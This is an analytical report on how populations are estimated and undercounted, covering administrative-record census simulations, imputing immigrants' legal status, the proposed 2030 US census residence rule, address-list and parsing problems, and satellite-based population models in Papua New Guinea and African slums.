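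A fall in the unauthorised population is still plausible, given the policy changes and the steep decline in border arrivals. The Migration Policy Institute thinks the population either decreased or stayed fairly constant in 2025. But the monthly figures are not a count of departures.

### A census made from records

The Census Bureau simulated a 2020 census using 31 sources, including tax, benefit and immigration records, and compared the result with the real one. These records can include some people who refuse to answer surveys but still file taxes, enrol in a programme or apply for a visa.

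The simulation depended on linking records for people who had neither a Social Security number nor a taxpayer number. The Bureau gave these people the substitute keys described earlier if their records had enough personal details, then used the keys to remove duplicates.

Brown and colleagues placed children who were missing from the main files at a parent's address where they could. They left out people with more than 12 addresses in two years, a pattern that suggests the software had merged different people. They also left out tourists, deported people with no sign of return, and visa holders who were abroad on census day and did not come back within 90 days.

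Many of the remaining people had more than one address, and the random forest described earlier divided each of them among their addresses. This step affects where the simulation places people but not the national total. It is probably less accurate for noncitizens, who appear in fewer files. The forest's training data also did not include anyone who avoids surveys.

Brown and colleagues' simulated population was 341.6 million, or 10.2 million more than the census counted. That is a difference of 3.0%, while the Census Bureau's earlier *Real-Time 2020 Administrative Record Census Simulation* (2023) gives 2.3%. Timing probably explains the gap of about 2.5 million people between the two simulated totals. The Bureau built its version on the same schedule as the census, while Brown and colleagues also used files that arrived in 2021. Late tax returns alone could have an effect of that size.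 In The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), former Bureau directors note that 3.7 million returns covering 5.2 million people came too late for the Bureau's simulation to use in state totals by the legal deadline.

The simulation had about as many citizens as the American Community Survey but at least 11 million more noncitizens. Of the noncitizens in the simulation, 11.69 million had unknown legal status, meaning that the files had no record of a lawful one. This is close to Homeland Security's estimate of 11.39 million for 2018 and 1.19 million above Pew's estimate for 2017. Most of the difference from Pew's figures was in the number of lawful noncitizens, especially visa holders.

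The match with the residual estimates is encouraging, but it doesn't validate them. Some people of unknown status may be lawful immigrants whose immigration file failed to link, which would make the count too high. Some people without status may be in no file at all, which would make it too low. The sizes of these errors are unknown.

### How many of these people did the census miss?

Brown and colleagues then looked for each person from the simulation in the 2020 census. When they found no matching key, they checked the person's address for a census record that had no key but listed the same sex, age group and Hispanic origin.

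| Group in the records | Linked by key | Possible match at the address | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 82.3% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Visa holders | 43.5% | 3.4% | 53.1% |
| Noncitizens of unknown legal status | 15.4% | 11.0% | 73.6% |

Among green-card holders, who have permanent residence, 67.2% linked by key.

The census may have counted some of the 85% of people of unknown status who were not linked to it. It contained 54.3 million person records without keys, and these people could be among them under another address or with different details. Brown and colleagues therefore made a looser comparison by county. For each combination of county, sex, age group and Hispanic origin, they scaled down the number of unlinked people in the simulation to match the number of census records without keys, and the people left over had no possible counterpart among those records.

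This left 6.4 million noncitizens who seemed to be missing from the census, of whom 3.6 million had unknown legal status. That is about 31% of the unknown-status group, which is much more believable than 85%. But the method assumes that unlinked people in the same county and demographic group were equally likely to be in the census whatever their legal status. If people without legal status were less likely to be in it, 3.6 million is too low.

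One explanation is that, as described earlier, 19.8% of noncitizens were at unlisted addresses, compared with 5.7% of citizens. People of unknown status made up 11.1% of those at unlisted addresses and 2.7% of those at listed ones. Homes can be missing from the list because they are hidden, informal or irregularly numbered.

The simulation also produced a higher Hispanic population than the census, 70.0 million compared with 62.1 million. If the simulation is right, the census missed a net 11% of Hispanic residents, more than double the 4.99% that the post-enumeration survey found. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers assigned ethnicity to people they couldn't link. But the survey would also underestimate the undercount if it had trouble reaching the same hidden homes and wary residents as the census.

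### Could the records be wrong instead?

Departures matter most for visa holders, because the government does not always record their exits. The simulation includes about 7 million visa holders, while Homeland Security's statistical model estimates 3.09 million. If the lower figure is right, departures could explain more than a third of the 10.2 million gap between the simulation and the census.

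Brown and colleagues have a good reason to doubt Homeland Security's lower estimate. About 3.05 million visa holders in their files linked directly to a census record, and possible matches at the same address raise that to 3.29 million. For Homeland Security's estimate to be right, the census would have had to count practically every visa holder in the country, even though it missed many other noncitizens. The true number is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

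Unrecorded departures are a weaker explanation for people of unknown status. Pew found that 66% of unauthorised adults in 2017 had lived in the United States for more than ten years, and long-settled people are less likely to have left between a tax return and census day.

Duplicate identities are harder to rule out. The researchers removed duplicates by key, but one person could have two keys, such as a regular key from a tax return and a substitute key from a file without the taxpayer number. They leave the question of how often this happened to future research. If one in ten of the 11.69 million people of unknown status were duplicates (a hypothetical rate), the true number would be about 1.2 million lower, a difference equal to about a third of the 3.6 million who seemed to be absent from the census.

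Unrecorded deaths are probably a small problem. They should inflate the simulated population most at older ages, but the simulation has fewer people aged 65 and over than the census does.

The geographic patterns give mixed support to the view that the census missed people without status. Across states, the gap between the simulation and the census correlates more strongly with the share of residents whose status is unknown (0.775) than with the share who are lawful noncitizens (0.594). The gap is also wider than average in the Texas border counties with many *colonias*. But the gap between the simulation and the Bureau's ordinary population estimates correlates more strongly with the lawful noncitizen share (0.635) than with the unknown-status share (0.556).

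The records are also incomplete. The researchers had driver's licence data from only five states. They found 1.5 million people in the census who seemed eligible for the simulation but had no recent record in it, and a fifth of these were Hispanic people aged 25 to 64. So the simulation could overcount visa holders and still undercount people who avoid the government.

Repeating the exercise would help settle some of this, but by 2023 several of the agreements under which the Bureau had received the data were inactive. In *Don't Leave Data on the Table* (2024), Brown and Murray-Close used a census simulation that combines records with survey answers.

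### Giving a legal status to each person

Researchers who want to know how many unauthorised immigrants work in construction or lack health insurance need the legal status of each survey respondent, not just a national total. Since the survey didn't ask about status, they impute it, which means filling it in from the person's other answers.

According to *Methodology B*, Pew's analysts first identify respondents who look like refugees, lawful temporary migrants or potential unauthorised immigrants. They use country of birth and year of arrival, among other details, to adjust the data for recent arrivals. They then assign every immigrant a legal status and raise the weights to allow for people the survey missed. A model generates the legal status column in what otherwise looks like ordinary survey data.

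Other researchers use a simple rule to identify people who are likely undocumented. In a study of how the choice of population totals affects survey results, Brown and colleagues followed earlier studies in applying the label to Hispanic noncitizens who had arrived more than five years earlier and had not finished high school. They applied the rule only to people aged 25 and over.

Other figures suggest that this rule misses most of the group. In the records, 18% of people of unknown status were not Hispanic. Pew estimated that 47% of likely undocumented immigrants aged 25 to 64 in 2007 had not finished high school, so the education test alone would exclude more than half. About a third of the unauthorised adults in Pew's 2023 estimate had arrived within the previous five years. The rule also includes Hispanic green-card holders with little schooling.

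These comparisons are only a rough check, because the benchmarks also rely on imputed or unknown status. The rule may still be useful for following a trend if the people it fails to identify change in the same way as those it identifies. It would be a poor basis for deciding a particular person's status.

The size of the imputed group also depends on the survey weights. When Brown and colleagues reweighted the survey to match the simulation's totals, the share of adults aged 25 and over who fit the same rule rose from 2.13% to 3.16%.

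Imputation can give a correct total while getting many individuals wrong. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 noncitizens lack legal status, and that a model classifies 80% of people with status and 80% of people without it correctly. The model will count 400 of the people without status, plus 100 who actually have it, for a correct total of 500. Now suppose that 50% of people without status lack health insurance, compared with 20% of those with status. The imputed data will show 44% and 26%, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 18.

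The bias can also go the other way. If a rule treats everyone with public health insurance as lawful, the data will show that no unauthorised immigrant has public insurance, whatever the truth is. A rule that classes people as unauthorised only if they lack a high school diploma distorts estimates of education in the same way.

Researchers can't detect either problem by checking an imputed total against a residual estimate. They need data on people whose real status they know and who have answered the same questions about work or insurance. Such people are hard to find in large numbers, and those willing to tell an interviewer that they lack status may differ from those who are not. An imputation model can therefore do well when tested on willing respondents and still fail for people who are afraid to answer.

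### The proposed rule for the 2030 census

Legal status has been a subject of research, but the Bureau's September 2026 proposal would make it a condition for being included in the count that decides House seats. According to News From The States, the proposal would exclude refugees, asylum seekers and people with temporary legal status as well as people without legal status, so the excluded group would be larger than the unauthorised population.

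The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) bases the change on "usual residence", which has guided the census since 1790. The Bureau argues that it has broad discretion to change the criteria for usual residence and has often done so. In 1970, for example, it began assigning troops stationed overseas to their home states.

The main precedent for the Bureau's rule is *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Bureau to count federal employees posted abroad. The court said that usual residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The Bureau now applies that idea to people inside the country. Under the rule, as quoted in Roll Call (2026), immigrants without legal status are "not true inhabitants" because they lack a sufficient tie and allegiance to the United States.

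The precedent supports the Bureau's discretion in general more than it supports using that discretion here. *Franklin* was about adding people who were away from a state but had kept their ties to it, whereas the proposal would remove people who live in one. Many of them also have long-standing ties. Pew Research Center estimates that 4.3 million unauthorised adults in 2023 had lived in the country for at least 18 years.

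MALDEF and the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) object to excluding people without legal status because the Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State". In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the demographer William Frey says the administration wants its own definition of "real Americans", which conflicts with what the census has counted for decades. Forty-five House Republicans support the exclusion. The Florida Attorney General petitioned the Census Bureau for a similar exclusion and for a question about everyone's immigration status.

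The proposal would also change where everyone else is counted. A person's usual residence would be the place where they "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April, and tax records would have to support it. In their letter, published by The Census Project, the former directors say this rule would confuse students, people with winter homes and people who move. Tax files leave out many children, and the address on a return may be a post office box, a business or a tax preparer's office. People can file as late as October, while the Bureau has to deliver state totals by 31 December.

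Most of the nearly 150,000 comments opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes, notes that the Bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. A question on legal status would have to meet those deadlines.

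### What the rule would require of status data

To apply the rule, the Bureau would need to know which residents are citizens or green-card holders. It could ask them, and it invited comments on a question about legal status. But people who fear deportation have a reason to skip the question, give a false answer or ignore the form. In focus groups before the 2020 census, participants said that undocumented immigrants feared the government would use their answers for immigration enforcement, although the law prohibits this. Existing questions may also produce errors. The American Community Survey's estimate of naturalised citizens is at least 1.7 million higher than the simulation's. Some respondents may have claimed citizenship they did not have, though outdated records could also explain part of the difference.

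The other option is to look people up. In 2020 the Bureau could not have done this for the 54.3 million census records without keys, about one in six. Based on Brown and colleagues' county comparison, roughly 12.6 million of those records were for noncitizens, leaving more than 40 million for citizens. If the Bureau treated a missing record as a sign that someone lacked legal status, most of the people it misclassified would be citizens. If it assumed that everyone without a record qualified, it would include many of the people the rule is supposed to exclude. A model could assign each of these people a status, but it would be prone to the imputation errors described above, and this time the result would affect how House seats are divided.

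Tax records might also become less useful. Almost 64% of people of unknown status in the simulation had filed an individual tax return. Law360's *IRS Floats Tax Return Form With Question About Citizenship* reports that the Internal Revenue Service has drafted a return that would ask filers about citizenship for the first time. If the question discouraged immigrants from filing, the Bureau would lose one of its best sources on them.

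Estimates of how many people the rule would remove differ by about 6 million. The simulation had about 18.7 million people in 2020 who were either visa holders or of unknown legal status, while Pew's estimates for around the same time imply about 12.7 million. The difference is equal to the population of about eight average House districts. The number of seats that would change hands depends on which states those people live in, and the simulation's location estimates are least certain for noncitizens.

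## What happens to homes without standard addresses?

Four steps must succeed before a counting model can produce a number for a home. The home must be on the agency's address list. Software must split the address into parts, such as street number, street name and unit, and then match those parts to tax, benefit or postal records. The agency must also place the home on a map so that its residents count towards the right area. A numbered house on a named street usually gets through all four steps, but homes with other kinds of address can fail at any of them.

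### The master address list

The US list is the Master Address File, an inventory that the Census Bureau tries to keep up to date (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Until 2000 the Bureau built a new list for each census. It now maintains one between censuses, mainly by adding addresses twice a year from the Postal Service's file of mail delivery points.

The National Academies examined the history of all 212 million entries on the address list at the end of the 2020 count. About 57 million were not used in that census, and many of those were duplicates. Of the other 155 million, 57% had first entered the list in the 2000 census and 33% had come from Postal Service files before 2020. If a home got no mail and the 2000 census missed it, there were few other ways for it to get onto the list.

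The 2020 census counted 2.2 million homes and other living quarters that were not in its starting workload. About 721,000 of them were new addresses that office staff checked and added after people responded without the identification code that the Bureau sends to listed homes. Workers who updated the list as they delivered questionnaires added another 401,000. A further 742,000 were old entries that the Bureau's filters had rejected but later operations restored. In several neighbourhoods around Dallas and Fort Worth, restored entries made up more than a fifth of the list.

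The count missed many other homes. The Bureau estimated that it had missed more than one in 20 homes on Native American reservations and about one in 25 in the most rural areas (Roll Call, 2022).

### Three homes that cause trouble

A rural route address such as "RR 2 Box 41" identifies a box on a mail carrier's route, not the location of a house. Many counties have given such homes street numbers so that ambulances can find them. The National Academies note that this conversion is not finished, so one house can have different addresses in different files. If the master list has the new street number and the family's tax return has the old box number, matching software may find no match or treat the two addresses as separate homes.

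A post office box is easy to match to a post office, but the family that uses it may live miles away. If no carrier delivers to their house, the Postal Service file may not include that house.

The third case is a cottage behind a house, with no number of its own. The National Academies give the example of a unit listed as "Apartment 2", "Apartment B", "back" or "basement" in different sources. If the address list has two of these labels, the census may count the residents twice. If it has only the front house, both families' records match to that house without any apparent error. The front family can then return a form for itself, leaving the Bureau no obvious reason to send anyone to ask about the cottage.

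*How low response among Latino immigrants will lead to differential undercount*, a study of California's San Joaquin Valley from before the 2020 census, uses the term "complex compounds" for properties with one postal address and additional dwellings that are often hidden. Researchers asked 418 Latino immigrants and children of immigrants about their housing and whether they had their own mailbox, a shared one, a post office box or no postal address. But the researchers left mail arrangements out of their undercount model because they could not estimate their effect. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue that hidden multi-family households are a significant cause of census undercounts.

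The *colonias* along the Texas-Mexico border can have all of these problems at once. In that region's Presidio County, only 27.4% of households answered the 2020 census on their own, compared with 67% nationally, according to *Who Trump's Census Changes Could Leave Uncounted*, an article from CEPR, a progressive think tank in Washington. Most households there therefore depended on a census worker's visit, and the Bureau plans visits from its address list. The figure doesn't measure address errors, because low response has many causes.

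### How failures multiply

The table below uses invented success rates for two kinds of home. Each rate applies only to homes that got through the previous step.

| | Standard address | Nonstandard address |
|---|---|---|
| On the master list | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Address split correctly | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Matched to records and mapped correctly | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **All steps correct** | **0.81** | **0.42** |

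The widest gap at any one step is 25 percentage points, but the final gap is 39. Fixing only one step has a limited effect. Even perfect software for splitting addresses would raise the success rate for nonstandard homes only from 42% to 60%.

The three rates can be multiplied because each was measured only on homes that passed the previous step. If the agency had instead measured each step separately on all nonstandard homes and found the same rates, the share of homes that pass every step could be anywhere from 25%, if different homes fail at each step, to 70%, if the same homes tend to fail each time. To find the actual share, the agency would have to follow individual homes through all three steps.

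The census may still count a home that fails a step. It may count the residents twice, put them in the wrong neighbourhood, or find them later through a visit.

### How well does software split up unfamiliar addresses?

Parsing an address means splitting it into labelled parts. *Multinational Address Parsing* (Yassine, Beauchemin and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks on addresses from 20 countries and tested them on addresses from 41 others. A model's score is the average share of labels it gets right in each address, so a model that gets one label wrong still receives most of the credit for that address.

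The models averaged more than 99% on new addresses from the 20 training countries. Results for the other countries varied widely. Every version scored over 99% on New Caledonia, but scores ranged from 24% to 49% on Hungary, 35% to 44% on Japan and 64% to 72% on Indonesia.

An experiment with South Korean addresses helps explain the failures. The models had scored almost 100% on these addresses, even when the component that represents words was trained only on French text. But South Korea was the only training country whose addresses put the province and city before the street. When the researchers rearranged 6,000 Korean addresses into the two orders used by other countries, accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 12% for random labels. The models had apparently memorised the order of Korean addresses instead of learning to recognise their parts.

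The researchers also tested addresses from the training countries that lacked a street name, postcode, city or province. Scores fell by 20 to 40 points. After they added incomplete addresses to the training data, the best model scored above 98% in nearly every country. Software can learn to handle incomplete addresses if someone collects and labels enough examples. Collecting them is harder in a settlement where residents give directions by landmarks and few written addresses exist.

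Large language models are trained on much broader data. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes a 2023 test of ChatGPT on 230,000 US addresses containing errors. It calls the results promising compared with older neural parsers, but the test used only three kinds of label. The review adds that most research covers only postal addresses, not places described in ordinary sentences.

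*A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models* (Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. The researchers gave the model instructions and two examples, then checked its output against fixed rules, such as whether the postcode belonged to the state. Their 1,500 records included 300 from Puerto Rico, 300 from other countries in several languages, and 500 artificial records with errors or missing parts. They report that the system got 99.8% of records completely right.

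Other figures in the paper suggest a slightly lower rate. The system got the unit number right only 99.3% of the time, so no more than 99.3% of records can be completely right. The accuracy figures for records with high, medium and low confidence average out to about 99.1%, which is still very good but means roughly nine errors per thousand records instead of two.

Records that the system scored below 70% confidence made up 4% of the total but about half of the errors, so a clerk could catch many mistakes by checking only those.

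The more important limitation is that the output format has 17 fields but none for a rural route, a post office box or an *urbanización*, the named development that distinguishes identical street addresses in many Puerto Rican towns. Even a model that parsed such an address correctly would have no field for this information. The paper also gives no separate accuracy for its Puerto Rican records.

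### Placing a home on the map

Geocoding turns an address into a location. A high match rate can be misleading, because placing a post office box at the post office counts as a match even though it doesn't locate the home. The Census Bureau (2024) said in a presentation that it had map points for about 94% of more than 144.5 million housing units, which leaves nearly 9 million without one. The Bureau may still know which census block those homes are in. The presentation doesn't break the figure down by area, so it doesn't show whether the missing points cluster in rural counties or on reservations.

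Newer systems try to locate homes from informal descriptions. *ReaGeo* (2026) skips the separate parsing step and has a language model produce the code for a small map cell. During training, the model works out where an address lies in relation to neighbouring ones, which should help with descriptions such as "two doors past the school". The method needs known addresses nearby to learn from, which may be scarce in an informal settlement.

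### The plan for 2030

Before recent censuses, the Census Bureau sent workers to check addresses on the ground, called address canvassing. It plans to almost eliminate this for 2030, according to *2030 Census* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses checked door to door | 145 million | 53.5 million | Only in rare cases |
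| Temporary workers hired for this | 150,000 | 32,000 | None |

The Bureau plans to update the list throughout the decade using satellite images, commercial data, and the mapping systems of state, local and tribal governments. It argues that these sources have improved enough to make a large field operation unnecessary, and that trained staff can check individual addresses as a last resort.

There is a good argument for this change. Workers visited 53.5 million addresses in 2020, but canvassing as a whole was the original source of only 633,000 addresses where the census later counted someone. That is about one for every 85 addresses visited, and less than half a percent of all the addresses the census counted. In a poster about its new methods, the Census Bureau estimates that replacing most field visits with office work in 2020 avoided about $674 million in costs. Updating the list continuously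 should also add new housing sooner than canvassing once a decade.

Canvassers confirm and correct existing entries as well as finding new addresses, so new addresses are only part of the value of their work. The yield of new addresses could also be low nationally but high in places with many unusual homes.

The Census Bureau has other ways to find homes. Its outline of the 2030 design includes targeted address updates while workers collect responses, and a better process for local governments to review the address list. In 2020, 3.2 million addresses originally came from local review, but the census counted people at only 1.2 million of them. The GAO explains that for 2030, staff will check every submitted address that doesn't automatically match the list. This should remove many invalid addresses, but it could also remove real homes if reviewers rely on images and can't see a second dwelling.

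### What can satellite images show?

For the 2020 census, nearly 150 full-time staff spent four years looking for changes in housing and completed more than 13 million reviews of census blocks. In a poster, the Census Bureau describes how it wants to automate this work.

1. Software compares recent satellite images with the usual appearance of the same land, looking for places where vegetation has given way to buildings or other artificial surfaces. Each pixel is 10 metres across.
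2. For areas with signs of change, the Bureau gets sharper images, and a neural network traces the outlines of buildings.
3. Staff review the outlines, add buildings that the network missed, and use the corrections to train it further.

This should work well for a new estate built on farmland, but it is much less suited to the homes discussed above. Converting a garage or basement may not change a building's outline. A cottage of 40 square metres would cover less than half of one pixel in the first step. A house that has stood unlisted for 20 years shows no change, so staff might see it only if something else in the area had changed. A building's outline also doesn't show how many households live inside.

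In its work on housing construction, the Census Bureau says that apartment buildings can be hard to distinguish from offices or hospitals when construction starts. Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about images and propose combining them with deep learning to find hidden multi-family households. The Bureau's poster doesn't mention such a method.

The poster also doesn't give an accuracy rate, overall or for particular types of home. The website for *Automated Change Detection in Geospatial Imagery*, xD's project with the Bureau's geography staff, lists the work as ongoing and describes the benefits it would bring "if successful". The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Evaluation*, published in October 2024, studied errors by field workers and how well canvassing from an office worked. It is a useful comparison but doesn't measure the automated system's error rate.

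Outside records could reveal some homes that images miss. For instance, two unrelated families filing taxes from one address might indicate a second dwelling. But records can't help with residents who don't appear in them, and many noncitizens' recorded addresses don't link to the list.

Critics mostly object to the lack of evidence. In Government Executive's *Census is planning on hiring fewer temporary workers for the 2030 count*, Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says the changes are not necessarily bad, but wants tests showing that the technology can find hidden homes and homes shared by several families. CEPR adds that rural households with post office boxes or shared mailboxes, and people on tribal lands, need persistent follow-up from trained workers.

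Funding for address updates is another concern. The Census Bureau (2025) asked Congress for $383 million more for the decennial census in the 2026 budget year than in 2024, but proposed cutting $13.7 million and 108 positions from the Geographic Support Program, which makes the continuous address updates.

A field canvass would also miss some concealed homes. Owners may not want officials to know about an illegal unit, and neighbours may not help. In the San Joaquin Valley survey, only 17% of respondents were willing to give a census worker information about their neighbours, even without a citizenship question. But a worker on the street can notice a second door or a path to a back building that a satellite image doesn't show.

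The Census Bureau could settle much of the disagreement by testing its automated system the way it tested field workers in 2020. In that test, it removed some valid addresses from the workers' lists and added some false ones, then checked whether the workers corrected them. For the automated system, it could use addresses that fieldwork has confirmed and report results separately for backyard units, *colonias* and reservations. The fieldwork on accessory dwelling units that it scheduled for September 2026 could supply some of these addresses. It has fewer opportunities to collect addresses from *colonias* and reservations, because it dropped western Texas and the tribal lands in Arizona from its 2026 field test, according to GAO's *2030 Census* (2026).

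## How accurate are population counts made from satellite images?

Where no usable address list exists, a government or aid agency can estimate an area's population from satellite images and a limited number of survey counts. These estimates tend to be better for large areas than for small ones, because some of the errors cancel. In *The validity of an area-based method*, researchers estimated the populations of 16 Ugandan fishing villages on Lake Victoria from satellite images and the population density of similar villages. Each of their three methods came within 2.2% of the total for all 16 villages, but the estimates for single villages were often far off.

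When counts from many places are added together, their errors cancel only if some counts are too high and others too low. In slums and under forest canopy, a model may err in the same direction everywhere, so the error in the total grows as more places are added.

### Top-down maps and bottom-up models

Most global population maps are top-down. The mapmaker starts with a census total for each district and divides it among small grid cells, often 100 metres across:

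*people in cell* = *district total* × *weight of cell* / *sum of weights in district*.

The simplest maps give the same weight to every cell, or to every cell with buildings. Others use a model to set the weights from features such as roads, slopes and lights at night.

Suppose 10,000 people live in a district, 7,000 of them in a slum and 3,000 in a suburb, and the slum's cells get 40% of the weight. With a perfect census, the map puts 4,000 people in the slum. It misplaces 3,000 people, but the district total is right. If the census missed 3,000 slum residents, the map distributes only 7,000 people and puts 2,800 of them in the slum. Better weights could correct the misplacement but not the undercount, because they only divide up the census total.

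A bottom-up model doesn't need a census total, because it extrapolates from full counts of a sample of small areas. *Advances in small area population estimation*, a review of these methods, calls a survey that provides such counts a microcensus. In simple form, the model has two equations:

*people* = *D* × *B*

log *D* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*.

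*B* is the number of buildings in an area and *D* is the number of people per building. *a* is the baseline. The *x* terms are features such as slope, rainfall and distance to a road, and the *b* terms are their effects, which the analyst estimates from the surveyed areas. The last term, *s*, adjusts for the province, the type of settlement and the neighbouring areas, so a count in one village also affects the estimates for nearby villages.

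Because the second equation uses a logarithm, each effect multiplies the density. Suppose the baseline is 5 people per building, steep slopes multiply it by 0.8, and the local adjustment multiplies it by 1.5. The model then predicts 6 people per building, or 360 people in an area with 60 buildings. The full model also allows for random variation. It generates many plausible sets of values for the unknown terms, calculates a population from each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

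*High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (2021) uses a model in which the effect of each feature can differ between types of settlement. This helps when the same feature relates to population differently in a town and a village, provided that the survey covered both.

A bottom-up model can account for people a census missed, but no census total constrains it. If it overestimates the number of people per building by 10% everywhere, the national figure will be 10% too high.

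### Papua New Guinea

In Papua New Guinea, a bottom-up population estimate differed from a later census by several times the estimate's stated margin of error.

Many people consider Papua New Guinea's 2011 census a failure, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*. To help prepare for the next one, the national statistics office worked with WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, on a model covering 32,100 census units. The team had counts for 16,903 units and used them to predict the other 15,197, according to WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023). Most of the counts came from a campaign that distributed mosquito nets between 2019 and 2021, and the rest came from a 2021 listing of urban buildings.

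Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*, give the cost of a special microcensus as one obstacle to such models in the rural tropics. Using these data avoided that cost. However, of the 17,788 units the net campaign covered, the team could match only 15,468 to the official map. Both sources had counts for 524 units, but the counts disagreed, with neither source consistently higher, so the team used the average.

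The satellite data also missed some settlements under permanent tree canopy. *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys*, a poster on the model by Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, cites a place in the Middle Sepik area where the malaria survey recorded 891 people, far more than the visible settlements would suggest.

The team responded by running the model in two stages. The first stage predicts the number of buildings in each unit from nearby units and from features such as slope and distance to roads. The second stage uses that corrected number as *B* and estimates the number of people per building. According to the poster, relative bias in the Papua New Guinea data was about a third lower than with a one-stage model.

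The correction is limited because the first stage learns from the same satellite data that miss buildings. If canopy hides half the houses in every forested unit, the first stage will predict too few houses there. The second stage can make up for this by assigning more people to each visible house, but only if canopy hides about the same share of houses in unsurveyed forest as in surveyed forest.

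To test the model, the team randomly split the surveyed units into five equal groups and predicted each group after fitting the model to the other four. This is a reasonable test of how well the model fills gaps between surveyed units, but weaker evidence about the 15,197 unsurveyed units, which could differ from the surveyed ones in remoteness or tree cover. Leaving out whole districts would have been a harder test, since the model could not have used data from neighbouring units.

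A random test wouldn't reveal an error common to all the counts either. For example, households might report extra members to a campaign that is giving away nets. If this made every count 10% too high, the predictions would also be 10% too high, but they would match the test data. WorldPop warns that systematic biases most likely remain.

### Which figure for Papua New Guinea is right?

The first results for Papua New Guinea gave a population of about 17 million, against a government estimate of 11 million. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that the government suppressed these results and that a revised estimate followed seven months later. The National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* gives the revised figure as 11,781,559. The office's 2024 census counted 10,185,363 people.

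In a booklet on Morobe province, the PNG National Statistical Office says the estimate has a 3% margin of error at the national level. If that means 3% either side, the range is about 11.43 to 12.14 million. WorldPop's data files instead express uncertainty as the full width of the 95% interval divided by the estimate. If the 3% was calculated that way, the range would be 11.60 to 11.96 million. The census count is well below both ranges.

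The real difference is larger because the population grew between 2021 and 2024. At the census's average growth rate of 2.6% a year, a population of 10.19 million in 2024 would have been about 9.4 million in 2021. The model's estimate is 25% above that.

The gap also varies by region. The table compares the 2021 estimate with the PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). The figures are in millions of people and are not adjusted for population growth between the two years.

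| Region | Model, 2021 | Census, 2024 | Model above census by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 | 3.63 | 26% |
| Islands | 1.76 | 1.48 | 19% |
| Momase | 3.04 | 2.75 | 10% |
| Southern | 2.41 | 2.32 | 4% |
| **Total** | **11.78** | **10.19** | **16%** |

Almost three-fifths of the national gap is in the Highlands, so a uniform error in the model or the census can't fully explain it. Census officials have argued that, outside the towns, a structure that looks like a house may not contain a household. Empty structures would inflate the estimate if they were more common in unsurveyed villages than in surveyed ones. Otherwise they might not, because the model learns the number of people per building from villages where someone counted the people.

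The census count might also be too low. It ran from June to October 2024, long enough for people to move and be missed or counted twice. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) says administrative and logistical problems delayed the census by more than three months, and reports an academic's criticism that its six questions fell short of United Nations standards. The delays are the more serious concern, because a headcount can be accurate even with a short questionnaire.

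Census workers visited 30,419 units, 1,681 fewer than the model covered. The office may have redrawn some boundaries, so this doesn't prove that workers missed anyone. But if they missed 1,681 units of average size, the count would be about 560,000 people too low, roughly a third of the unadjusted gap.

The model would be right only if the census missed about 20% of the population. That is a lot, but South Africa's statistics office estimated that its own 2022 census missed 31%.

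An earlier projection fits the census better. *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (Bourke and Allen, 2023) gave a mid-2020 population of 8.8 to 9.6 million. Growth of 2.6% a year would bring that to between 9.8 and 10.6 million by 2024, a range that includes the census count. However, Bourke and Allen started from the 2000 census and used growth rates between earlier censuses, so their projection would also leave out any remote villages that censuses have repeatedly missed.

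Both figures are still in official use. UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, had supported the modelling work, but its *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025) presents the census total as the country's population. The official projections that UNFPA released with the statistics office start from the modelled 11.78 million and reach 20 million by 2045.

A follow-up survey could help decide between them if it sampled census units independently of both the census and the net campaign and included units under heavy canopy. For now, the 3% margin is not a believable measure of the total uncertainty, because the revision from 17 million to 11.78 million was about 15 times as large.

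### Slums

Slums cause a different problem, because the buildings are usually visible but the number of people inside them is not.

Researchers compared nine gridded population datasets with residents' own counts in 118 slums in Lagos and Port Harcourt, Nigeria, and Nairobi, Kenya. The counts came from a campaign by Slum Dwellers International, a federation of community groups. Residents generally marked and counted every front door, asked a sample of households how many people lived there, and multiplied the number of doors by the average household size. They then agreed on the result at an open meeting.

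All nine datasets gave populations far below these counts. The best one, which Facebook and Columbia University built from sharp images of buildings, typically included only 39% of the residents. On average, the datasets missed between 2,853 and 7,638 people per settlement.

The residents' counts are also estimates. Communities use them to lobby for services, which gives residents a reason to inflate them, and nobody had verified them independently. The researchers checked the counts against satellite images and removed settlements where the figures looked doubtful. Some exaggeration is plausible, but for the best dataset to be right, residents would typically have had to overstate their numbers about two and a half times, which is implausible across most of the 118 settlements.

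One of the nine datasets, which multiplies the number of buildings by three averages, shows how such a large error can arise. For urban Kenya, the averages were 3.6 people per household, 1.1 households per building, and 63% of buildings used as homes, or about 2.5 people per building. Many buildings in Nairobi's slums contain several one-room homes. If ten families of three live in one building, the dataset misses more than nine-tenths of the residents. Software can also mistake a row of touching roofs for a single building, which lowers the estimate further.

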